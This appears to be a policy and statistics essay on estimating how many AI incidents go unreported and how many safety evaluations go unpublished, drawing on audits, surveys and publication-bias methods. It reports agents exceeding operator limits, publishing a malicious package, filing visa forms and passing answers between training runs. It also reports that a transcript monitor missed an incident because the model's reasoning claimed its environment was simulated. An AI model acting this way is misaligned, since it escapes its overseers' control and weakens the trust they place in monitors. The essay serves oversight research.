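The federal government's position changed on 9 October, after Anthropic told it about the visa applications and other incidents. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published a statement from the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI. The task force said that all AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". It did not specify penalties or how the government would enforce this. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents to the government.

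Three federal agencies then published voluntary guidance that defines incidents much more broadly than the state laws do. Hoefer explains that it covers "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator had set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An action does not count as a control incident if the main cause was an attacker manipulating the model.

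Hoefer argues that the visa applications look like a control incident under this definition, although nobody hacked anything and the State Department processed none of the forms. Some of the incidents in OpenAI's six reports might qualify too, such as the one in which models used an internal software store to pass answers between separate training runs. Events that had no chance of entering a state's record would therefore have some chance of entering the federal one.

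That chance depends on incentives that could work in opposite directions. A demand from the White House puts pressure on companies to report, even without stated penalties. But Hoefer warns that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Economists' models predict that companies facing this kind of harm from disclosure will keep their worst news private. Because the guidance is voluntary, changes in the first federal counts will also reflect how many companies take part, not just how many incidents occur.

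### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an 18 September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies' own disclosures, hacked firms and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so the brief concludes that those laws have important gaps. Most of its seven recommendations would change a specific part of the reporting probability.

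Two of them extend the duty to report to near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These two would improve an estimate the most, because they would give incidents like those at Hugging Face and Google a chance of entering an official record.

The brief's other recommendations concern detection and matching. Rules about which data developers must preserve would let investigators find incidents months later, as Anthropic did in its old test transcripts. More reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer would help with cases like the 14 websites the volunteers found, most of which nobody can assign to a company. The brief also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which could establish when a company knew about them.

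GovAI proposes pilot schemes that address developers' fear of liability by giving them some legal protection for early and candid reports. But the reporting rate among participants could be a poor guide to the rate elsewhere, because a developer that expects to have little to report has less to lose by joining.

The last recommendation is that developers plan how to fix failures, that someone checks they have done so, and that the lessons are shared with the rest of the industry. Sharing them would make developers' reports even less independent of one another, since each report would lead other developers to look for the same fault. That is good for safety, but it means one developer's reports cannot serve as the second list for another's.

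## Audits and surveys: measuring reporting rates directly

To measure a developer's reporting rate, an analyst needs a set of incidents found independently of the developer's reports. The rate is the share of those incidents that the developer also reported. The public cases from 2026 do not provide such a set, because one disclosure repeatedly led to another. Researchers in other fields have had to build such sets deliberately.

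### Reporting rates in other fields

Doctors can report suspected side effects of medicines to a regulator, but many do not. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers looked for side effects independently, for example by monitoring patients closely, and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had not been. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so one report could represent between 6 and 50 reactions. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In hospitals, it was 95% even for serious reactions.

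Criminologists measure reporting rates by asking victims. The US National Crime Victimization Survey interviews people in a random sample of households about recent crimes against them and whether the police learned of each one. In 2022, the police knew of about 42% of violent crimes and 32% of property crimes. The survey cannot cover murder, and it misses crimes that the victim never noticed. Unnoticed incidents would be a serious gap in a similar survey for AI, since the first two organisations that Anthropic contacted about its July incidents had not detected anything.

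The US national count of workplace injuries relies on logs that employers keep. Rosenman and colleagues (2006), in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, matched Michigan's part of that count against workers' compensation claims and other state records. They found that the national count had missed 61% of the cases, or up to 68% when they included a capture-recapture estimate of the cases missing from every source.

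Insurance claims can serve the same purpose for cyberattacks, because a company that keeps an attack out of the news may still want its insurer to pay. One comparison used more than 30,000 US cyber insurance policies to estimate how often attacks occur, and more than 100,000 publicly reported incidents to estimate how often they become public. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the number of attacks per public report, which is the Horvitz-Thompson weight. The weight could exceed 100 for low-revenue companies and was close to one for high-revenue companies. For some large companies it fell below one, which would mean that more attacks became public than took place. Small numbers probably explain this, but it could also mean that insured companies differ from the rest.

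Zens and Sigman (2026) had no such outside source for *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*. They started from 1,562 fatal incidents in a UN migration agency database. They sorted the sources for each incident into four lists (international organisations, governments, charities and the media) and used the overlaps to estimate how many incidents were on none of them. Their model allows the lists to influence one another and the number of deaths to affect an incident's chance of being reported.

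They estimate that the database contains 53% to 72% of the fatal incidents between 2014 and 2025, and 62% to 81% of the deaths. The second range is higher because larger incidents were more likely to be recorded. If the same pattern holds for AI, an analyst who used the recorded share of harm to estimate the recorded share of incidents would get too high a figure.

One team compiled all four lists, a weakness the AI Incident Database shares. If the team already had a UN report of a shipwreck, it may not have noted that a newspaper covered it too. The lists would then appear to overlap less than they did, and the estimated total would tend to be too high. Zens and Sigman suggest studying such biases with targeted audits of individual incidents.

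The table shows what 15 reported AI incidents would imply if each of these rates applied to them.

| Field | Evidence other than the reports | Share reported | Total implied by 15 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on the smallest US companies | Insurance claims | Can be under 1% | Over 1,500 |
| Side effects of medicines | Patient monitoring and similar checks | 6% (median) | 250 |
| Workplace injuries in Michigan | Compensation claims and other records | 32–39% | 38–47 |
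| Violent crime in the US | Interviews with victims | 42% | 36 |
| Fatal migrant incidents | Overlap between sources | 53–72% | 21–28 |

The totals range from 21 to more than 1,500, and we have no good reason to pick one row over another. A reporting rate is specific to a reporting system and depends on who looks for incidents, what they count and what they risk by reporting. A doctor who reports a side effect loses some time, whereas a developer that reports an escaped agent may face lawsuits and an investigation.

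The rates also vary within each field and change over time. The migrant database relied mainly on media reports and one UN office until 2017, then gained more sources and dedicated staff. AI developers' practices have changed much faster, so even a rate measured at the right company in 2025 could be wrong for 2026.

### Insurance claims that have yet to arrive

Insurers already use a form of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator for reports that are late. At the end of a year, an insurer owes money for accidents that nobody has told it about yet, and it has to set aside a reserve for them. Calcetero Vanegas, Badescu and Lin (2025), in *A Population Sampling Framework for Claim Reserving in General Insurance*, treat all the accidents so far as the population and the reported claims as the sample. Each claim's reporting probability is

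π = P(reporting delay ≤ time since the accident),

which can also depend on the type of claim and its size. The estimated total cost is the sum of each reported claim's cost divided by its π. The unreported part is the sum of cost × (1 − π)/π, where the fraction is the number of unreported claims for each reported one.

Suppose 40% of claims arrive within one month of an accident and 80% within three. An insurer has 20 claims from accidents one month ago and 40 from accidents three months ago. The estimated number of accidents is 20/0.4 + 40/0.8 = 100. The insurer has received 60 claims, so it can expect 40 more.

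Calcetero Vanegas and colleagues recommend methods from survival analysis, which can correct for the lack of the slowest claims in the data on delays. They also warn that unreported claims may differ from reported ones, a problem they say actuaries often overlook.

The method works because most claims arrive eventually. The policyholder wants to be paid, so π rises towards one as time passes. An AI developer has no payment to collect and may never report. Its reporting probability is the product of two parts:

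p(t) = r × F(t),

where r is the chance that an incident is ever reported and F(t) is the share of those eventual reports that arrive within time t. Data on delays can reveal F but not r.

For instance, suppose half of all eventual reports arrive within 4 months and 90% within 12. If a record holds 6 incidents from 4 months ago and 9 from 12 months ago, the insurer's method gives 6/0.5 + 9/0.9 = 22 incidents from those two periods that will eventually become public. That is also the true total if developers eventually report every incident. If they report only 40%, the true total is 55, but the reporting delays would look the same.

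The correction is still worth making as long as delays have not changed. But r has to come from another source, and the most direct one is a search of the developer's own records.

### Anthropic's search of its own runs

The largest such search made public is Anthropic's July review of 141,006 cybersecurity runs, which found three incidents. The company tried to examine every run in which a model could have reached the internet, so each such run had an inspection probability of one. The weighted estimate is therefore also three, with no sampling error.

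That estimate was too low by at least one because the AI agents that Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed the set containing a fourth incident, from January. The list of runs was therefore incomplete, and some runs that should have had an inspection probability of one had a probability of zero. Survey statisticians call such a list the sampling frame, and faults in it can't be detected from the results.

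Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, the logs of agents working for other agents, and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude, the company's model, reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

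This is good evidence that few comparable break-ins remain undiscovered in those transcripts, but the search had limits:

- The first scan looked for internet access, so it was not designed to find incidents that stayed inside the company's network, such as a model tampering with another team's code.
- The result depends on a severity threshold. Later in September, Anthropic found the false murder tip and the visa applications, which it considered much less severe.
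- It did not cover the test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's model, because the institute held those records.
- Customers' use of the models is a separate population. Safeguards on released models make some incidents less likely there, but far more people use them.

The search also does not give Anthropic's reporting rate. The company published all of these incidents after finding them, but it chose whether and where to look.

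### How a random audit works

In a random audit, the auditor obtains a numbered list of all the runs in a period, uses random numbers to select some of them, and examines each selected run for incidents. The probability that a run is inspected is therefore known from the audit's design, as in the surveys for which Horvitz and Thompson developed their estimator, and does not depend on how embarrassing an incident is.

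In an invented example, an auditor examines a random 10% of a developer's runs and finds three incidents, each confined to one run. Each counts as ten, so the estimated total is 30. The usual normal interval runs from −2 to 62, which is useless here because the number of incidents can't be negative. An exact method based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, gives an interval from about 6 to 88.

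The width of the interval depends mainly on how many incidents the auditor finds. If a 10% sample at a larger developer contained 30 incidents, the estimate would be 300, with an interval from about 202 to 428. The upper limit would be about twice the lower one, instead of 14 times.

Serious incidents may be too rare for auditing a random sample of runs to work well. Anthropic's first three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs. A random 10% sample would have contained none of the six about 53% of the time, and the auditor would have estimated zero incidents. The incident that spread over four runs had a 34% chance of appearing in the sample, so its weight would have been 2.9. The other two had a 10% chance each, so their weights would have been 10.

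The problem is worse among the roughly 472 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan did not flag. If an auditor drew 10,000 of them at random and found no incidents, the 95% upper bound for that group would still be about 140,000 incidents. If the auditor found one, the estimator would count it as about 47,000, much as it gave Jumbo a very large weight in Basu's circus example.

Auditors can reduce this problem by sampling some groups more heavily. They might examine every run that a monitor flagged, a tenth of the other cybersecurity tests and a small fraction of everything else. The estimator allows for this because each run's probability of being sampled is known. The estimated total for the last group will still be very uncertain, and publishing its range separately is more honest than only including it in a single combined figure.

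### Using an audit to measure the reporting rate

An audit can also help interpret a developer's reports. In a second invented example, an auditor finds 20 incidents in a random sample of runs and checks them against the public record. The developer had reported 5 of them, so the estimated reporting rate is 0.25. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a range from 0.11 to 0.47.

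If the developer has reported 15 incidents in total for the period, the estimate is 15/0.25 = 60 incidents, and the range for the rate implies between 32 and 134. A more cautious method widens this to 31 to 173. Both ranges leave out chance variation in the number of reports, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

This is a capture-recapture estimate with the audit as the second list, which gives 15 × 20/5 = 60. The lists are independent because the audit sampled runs at random. Unlike the first design, this one works without knowing what fraction of the runs the auditor examined, but every incident in the count must have had a chance of being sampled.

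It also requires the analyst to fix the list of reports before the audit starts. If the developer learns which runs are in the sample and quickly publishes 5 more of the 20 incidents, the record grows to 20 reports and the measured rate rises to 0.5. The estimate then falls from 60 to 40, although the actual number of incidents has not changed.

Each developer needs its own audit, using the same definition and covering the same months. A partial precedent is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the evaluation organisation METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single four-week period. METR did not aim to count incidents, and all four companies took part by choice.

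### What an auditor overlooks

An auditor can examine a run that contains an incident and fail to notice it. The chance that the auditor lists an incident is therefore the chance that they inspect the run multiplied by the chance that they recognize the incident if they do.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in an appendix on internal monitoring, describes one of the company's monitors, which uses a language model to review transcripts after the fact. Anthropic ran it on the three incidents from July and found that it would have caught two. It would probably have missed the worst one, in which the Mythos 5 model published a malicious software package, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this claim.

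When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. But it flagged another incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm, and would have missed it without the reasoning. An auditor using such a monitor should probably run it both with and without the reasoning.

If an auditor recognised two thirds of incidents, the three incidents found in the 10% sample would imply a total of 3/(0.1 × 2/3) = 45 instead of 30. This correction is very uncertain because the recognition rate comes from only three cases. Two successes in three tries are compatible with a rate anywhere from 9% to 99%, and at 9% the total would be more than 300. The three cases also exclude any incident that both the monitor and Anthropic's original search would have missed.

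A better approach is to plant transcripts of known incidents among the sampled runs without telling the reviewers which they are. The share that the reviewers catch estimates their recognition rate, at least for the kinds of incident planted. Developers could help create realistic transcripts, since Anthropic has already built simulated versions of its own incidents to test newer models.

Overlooked incidents matter less when an audit is meant to measure a reporting rate. If the auditor misses reported and unreported incidents equally often, the rate of 0.25 is still correct on average. But an auditor who has read the developer's reports will recognise those incidents more easily. Suppose the auditor recognised all 5 reported incidents in the sample but only 15 of the 30 unreported ones. The true rate is then 5/35, or 0.14, and the 15 reports imply 105 incidents instead of 60. Auditors should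 therefore finish their search before they see the reports.

### Records that auditors do not see

Auditors also depend on the developer for the list of runs. If a developer had 30 incidents and 10 of them were in runs missing from the list, a 10% sample of the list would give an estimate of 20 on average. Auditors could compare the list with records the developer keeps for other reasons, such as bills for computing time, to check that no large group of runs is missing.

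Some AI activity may leave no records to audit. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August risk report, has a section on an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. If nobody kept transcripts of such agents, even a perfect audit of transcripts would have zero probability of finding their incidents.

METR's review of the same risk report shows how little an outsider can judge from documents alone. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but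 they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An analyst who estimated the chance of detection from the public version would therefore probably set it too high and underestimate the number of incidents. The reviewers had no transcripts to sample, so they could not estimate how much weaker the monitoring was.

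A few days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get much better access, similar to an employee's. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the terms. Six researchers receive company laptops, office space and internal tools, and METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, model architectures and communications protected by attorney-client privilege.

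The exception for privileged material could matter for incidents, because companies often have lawyers direct an investigation when they expect to be sued. But METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In November, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment covered how far AI speeds up research, which is commercially sensitive, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. Competitors would learn much less from a count of incidents. A developer could allow an auditor to publish the number of runs sampled, the number of incidents found and the number already reported, while keeping every detail of the incidents confidential. Those three figures are enough to repeat the calculations above.

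With the new access, the researchers decide what to look at and follow what seems important, so their review is not a random audit. That is the right way to find the worst problems, but it gives each incident an unknown chance of discovery. With access to internal tools, METR might also be able to draw a random sample.

### Asking the staff

An anonymous survey of employees could identify some incidents that no transcript search would reveal. It would mainly measure disclosure, the last of the three steps in the reporting probability, because employees can say whether the company published an incident they know about but cannot describe one that nobody detected.

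Counting employees' survey answers directly would give the wrong reporting rate, because more people hear about major incidents than minor ones. Suppose a company reported 10 incidents, each known to 20 employees, and did not report 30 others, each known to 2 employees. If everyone describes every incident they know of, the survey collects 200 descriptions of reported incidents and 60 of unreported ones. The apparent reporting rate is 77%, but the true rate is 25%.

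The survey can correct for this by asking how many colleagues also knew about the incident and dividing the weight of each description by that number plus one. The 200 descriptions then count as 10 incidents and the 60 as 30, which gives the correct rate. This is again inverse weighting, since an incident that more people know about has more chances to enter the survey. Employees will not know the exact number, but a rough guess should remove most of the error.

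Employees may also fear that the company will identify them. Randomised response protects them by adding chance to their answers. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so a "yes" does not prove anything about the person who gave it. Suppose the question is whether they know of an incident that the company recognised but did not disclose, and 60 of 100 people answer "yes". About 50 of them would have done so because their coin landed heads. The remaining 10 come from the roughly 50 people who answered truthfully, so the estimated share is 20%. The added chance makes this estimate less precise, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 39%. The result is also a share of employees, not of incidents.

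Audits of workplace injury records show the risk of auditing late. In a 2009 report on federal audits of employers' injury logs, the US Government Accountability Office found that inspectors did not always interview workers. Many workers had left by the time of an audit, about two years after the injuries. The office also surveyed occupational health practitioners, and more than a third said they had felt pressure to provide insufficient treatment so that an injury would not have to be logged. Neither the missed interviews nor the pressure on practitioners would be apparent from the logs.

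Staff at AI developers need permission to talk to interviewers. For METR's separate investigation of the four break-ins, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information and to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks.

### Who has the power to audit

Most of this access depends on the developers' consent. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies had agreed to hire theirs by 31 December. A company that expects an audit to go badly can still withdraw or negotiate narrower access.

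The EU has the strongest legal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these powers with fines. But the power to evaluate a model may not include the power to sample the logs of a company's internal tests. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, which might exclude many of the incidents from 2026.

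California's SB 53 requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, but it does not require audits. From 2027, the state must publish yearly summaries of the incident reports and whistleblower reports it receives. A capture-recapture estimate could use the two sets of reports as its two lists, but only officials with the original reports could find the overlap, because the published summaries will be aggregated and anonymised.

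Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028. The audits could estimate each developer's reporting rate if auditors are allowed to draw a random sample from a complete list of runs, including internal tests.

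## Unpublished safety evaluations: correcting for selective publication

An auditor with a complete list of a developer's internal tests could also count the safety evaluations that the developer ran but never published, but no such list is public. Researchers in medicine and economics have the same problem with unpublished studies, and some of their corrections use the same inverse-probability weights as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator.

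### What counts as one evaluation

The share of evaluations that a developer publishes depends on whether an evaluation means a test, a test of one model version, a single run or a whole report. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests on each of five successive versions of a model, then publishes only the 20 results for the final version. The published share is 100% if each test counts as one evaluation, but 20% if each test of each version counts separately.

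Reports are also hard to count. According to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Google DeepMind spread its public safety case for Gemini 3 Pro across a model card, a frontier-safety report and a methodology supplement, which could count as one report or three. Reports also differ in how much they contain. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) compared 22 model and system cards and found that some report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful.

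The most useful unit to count is usually one test on one model version, with exact repeats counted together. The analyst also needs a rule for repeats that are not exact, such as whether to count one evaluation or five when a developer tries five scoring methods on a test and publishes one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, lists 29 choices open to an evaluator and finds that the scoring method can create or reverse an apparent result.

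### Publishing after seeing the result

A developer may not notice every incident, but it normally knows which tests it has run. A test's chance of publication therefore depends mostly on whether the developer decides to disclose it after seeing the result. *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* defines publication bias as a study's chance of being published depending on its results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with positive results.

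The developer also controls how many evaluations are run. It can repeat a test until the result is favourable, or skip a test because it doesn't want to know the result. Unlike a large number of unreported incidents, a large number of unpublished evaluations is therefore not a bad sign in itself. A careful developer might test many early versions, fix the problems it finds and publish only the results for the version it releases. For judging safety, it matters more whether the unpublished results are worse than the published ones.

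### Correcting with a trial registry

Many medical researchers register a trial before they run it, so the registry lists the trial even if its results are never published. Huang, Morikawa and colleagues (2021) use these entries in *Adjusting for publication bias in meta-analysis via inverse probability weighting* to correct the estimated average effect of a treatment. They know the results of N published trials, but only the planned number of patients for M unpublished trials.

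They assume that a trial's probability of publication, π, depends on its t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. One of the curves they use is

log(π/(1 − π)) = β₀ + β₁t.

To find the two coefficients, they look for values that satisfy two equations:

Σ 1/πᵢ = N + M

Σ √nᵢ/πᵢ = Σ √nᵢ over all N + M trials,

where nᵢ is the number of patients in trial i and the sums on the left cover only the published trials. The sum of 1/πᵢ is the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the number of trials. Here the registry supplies that number, and Huang and colleagues work backwards from it to the publication probabilities. They then weight each published trial by 1/πᵢ, as well as by its precision, to estimate the average effect.

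A test of the method used 73 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, of which 50 were published. The average effect was 0.409 in the published trials and 0.344 in all 73. Without using the results of the 23 unpublished trials, the method gave estimates between 0.330 and 0.339, depending on the curve. These are much closer to 0.344 than the published average is, although one of the 95% intervals, from 0.219 to 0.419, still included 0.409.

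A small invented example shows how a registry makes this possible. A developer has registered 30 short safety tests and 30 long ones, and has published 36 results:

| | Registered | Published, favourable | Published, unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tests | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| Long tests | 30 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 32 | 4 |

Subtraction shows that 24 results are unpublished, so the analyst doesn't need an estimator for the count. To estimate what those results were, assume that the chance of publication depends only on whether the result is favourable. Let each published favourable result represent u tests and each unfavourable one represent v. The weighted counts must match the registry:

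20u + v = 30

12u + 3v = 30

The solution is u = 1.25 and v = 5, so the developer publishes favourable results with probability 0.8 and unfavourable ones with probability 0.2. The 60 tests then include 40 favourable and 20 unfavourable results. A third of all results are unfavourable, compared with 11% of the published ones.

With so few tests, a small change in the data can greatly change the estimate. If the developer had published two unfavourable short tests instead of one, the same equations would give favourable results a publication probability of 1.2, which is impossible. Huang and colleagues had a similar difficulty with 15 trials of the drug clopidogrel, three of them unpublished. One of their curves suggested that publication depended on the results, while another suggested that it barely did. In their simulations, using the wrong curve could introduce considerable bias, though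 less than making no correction.

### Correcting without a registry

Economists have developed ways to estimate publication probabilities from published results alone. Andrews and Kasy (2017), in *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, do this with replications, in which researchers repeat each published study on a new sample. If publication did not depend on the results, the original and repeated results would follow the same pattern, and swapping them would make no difference. Selection breaks this symmetry. For any two results a and b,

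p(b)/p(a) = (frequency of b followed by a)/(frequency of a followed by b),

where p is the probability of publishing the original result.

Suppose the developer in the invented example has no registry, but outsiders repeat each of its 36 published tests on the same model version. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, eight favourable results become unfavourable and two unfavourable ones become favourable. The developer is therefore 8/2 = 4 times as likely to publish a favourable result as an unfavourable one.

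This ratio is enough to correct an average. Giving favourable results a weight of 1 and unfavourable ones a weight of 4 produces 32 and 16, so a third are unfavourable, as before. This is a Hájek average, which divides by the sum of the weights, so a common factor in the probabilities cancels. It does not cancel in the estimated number of tests, which is the sum of the weights itself. All of these probabilities fit the published results equally well:

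| Probability of publishing a favourable result | Probability of publishing an unfavourable result | Estimated tests | Unpublished tests | Unfavourable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 48 | 12 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 60 | 24 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 120 | 84 | 33% |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 600 | 564 | 33% |

Andrews and Kasy say that their methods identify publication probabilities only "up to scale", meaning that they give the ratio between the probabilities but not their actual values. Because no probability can exceed 1, the ratio still sets a minimum for the total: ignoring sampling error, the developer must have run at least about 48 tests. Only outside information, such as a registry, can set a maximum.

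Andrews and Kasy applied the method to replications in experimental economics and psychology, and estimated that journals were over 30 times more likely to publish statistically significant results than insignificant ones. Their other method, which needs no replications, compares precise studies with imprecise ones and assumes that the true effects do not differ systematically between the two groups. For minimum wage studies, they estimated that results showing a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

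Either method could fail for AI evaluations. Outsiders can repeat a test only if they have the questions, the scoring method and the same model version, and developers often withhold dangerous questions, for example about biology. Comparing results by precision would fail if developers ran longer tests on the capabilities that worried them most, because precision would then be related to the true result.

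### Estimating the number of unpublished studies

Gleser and Olkin (1996) proposed using p-values to estimate the number of unpublished studies. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. When there is no effect, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about five in 100 studies will have one below 0.05. Five published studies with p-values below 0.05 could therefore come from a total of about 100, with the rest unpublished.

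Eberly and Casella (1999), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Number of Unseen Studies in a Meta-Analysis*, set out the formula. If the literature contains the m smallest p-values from all the studies, and the largest of those m is p₍ₘ₎, the estimated number of studies is

N̂ = (m − 1)/p₍ₘ₎.

The formula assumes there is no real effect, that researchers published the m studies with the smallest p-values, and that any other published studies are a random sample of the rest. It is unbiased if these assumptions hold and m is known in advance. In practice, analysts have to choose m from a plot of the data, which introduces bias.

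Eberly and Casella applied this method to studies of whether lead exposure lowers children's IQ. Seven studies measured lead in blood. With m = 6 and a sixth p-value of 0.05, the estimate is 5/0.05 = 100 studies, and the lower bound is 8. For five studies that measured lead in teeth, the estimate is 25 and the lower bound is 7.

Their own model gives much smaller totals, averaging about 7 to 11 blood studies and 5 to 13 tooth studies. It does not assume that lead has no effect. If lead does lower IQ, small p-values are expected and do not imply that researchers hid many failed studies. But the model does assume that researchers publish every significant result and a fixed share of the others. Eberly and Casella tried shares from 10% to 90% because they could not determine the right one from the data.

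Rosenthal's fail-safe number, another common figure, is the number of unseen studies averaging no effect that would be needed to overturn the combined result. It is 66 for the blood studies, but this is not an estimate of how many such studies exist.

Gleser and Olkin's formula would rarely work for AI safety evaluations, because most evaluations produce scores, such as the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, rather than p-values. An analyst has no reason to expect these scores to be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and so cannot infer from a cluster of good scores how many bad ones are missing.

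### Private tests on a public leaderboard

The clearest count of unpublished AI evaluations comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. It measures users' preferences, not safety, but developers have the same reason to publish selectively as they do with safety evaluations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the site let some developers test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred.

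The researchers collected about 5,800 of these comparisons between January and March 2025 and traced unnamed variants to their developers. Meta had 27, all in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. The startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Including a separate leaderboard for vision would raise Meta's count to 43. Singh and colleagues consider even their main counts very conservative, because they exclude specialised leaderboards. (Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competing developer, and submitted private variants of their own to study the effect.)

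"The Leaderboard Illusion" measures the advantage a developer gains on Chatbot Arena by testing several private variants and publishing only the best score. The researchers could not see other developers' private scores, so they used their own models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A developer that published only the higher score would gain several places, partly or entirely by chance.

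Inverse weighting cannot correct for a developer publishing only its best score, because every lower score then has a publication probability of zero, which violates positivity. Knowing the number of variants still helps. The scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies with that standard error, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average. An analyst could subtract that amount only if they knew about the other 26 copies.

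### What developers publish about safety tests

Outsiders mostly know which safety evaluation reports are missing or late, not how many tests developers ran. Fortune (2025) and Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, described several gaps in safety reporting. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared what developers had published about particular risks.

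| Developer | Model | What it published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No model card by 9 April 2025, despite testing before release | Fortune |
| OpenAI | Deep Research | A system card, weeks after the first release | Fortune |
| Meta | Llama 4 | A report that critics found short and lacking in detail | Fortune |
| xAI | Grok 4 | No system card at release, though xAI said it had run internal evaluations | Nolan |
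| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus | Ten or more evaluations of biological and chemical risk | Future of Life Institute |
| DeepSeek | R1 | No evaluations of biological and chemical risk | Future of Life Institute |

None of these entries gives a publication rate. Anthropic's ten or more evaluations could be all it ran or a small selection. DeepSeek may have run no tests, or it may have run some and published no results. Some tests took place at xAI, but because the record contains no results from them, weighting cannot recover how many there were.

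Disclosure practices have also changed since then. Campsie and colleagues note that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with extensive documentation, so a rise in the number of tests xAI published with that release may reflect only that change.

The largest count covers Chinese developers. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 releases had a published safety result that matched a specific model, and nine of those had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

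Using 3.6% as the publication probability for evaluations would be a mistake, because dividing 31 by 0.036 only returns the number of releases, which was already known. There might be no unpublished results if the companies tested only the 31 models. There are 826 if they ran one test on every model, and there could be far more, because companies can run many tests on each model.

A list of releases also leaves out models that never reach the public. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026), an automated summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns before its planned October release. A cancelled model's tests may be among the most informative, since their results could have led to the cancellation.

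### What could serve as a registry

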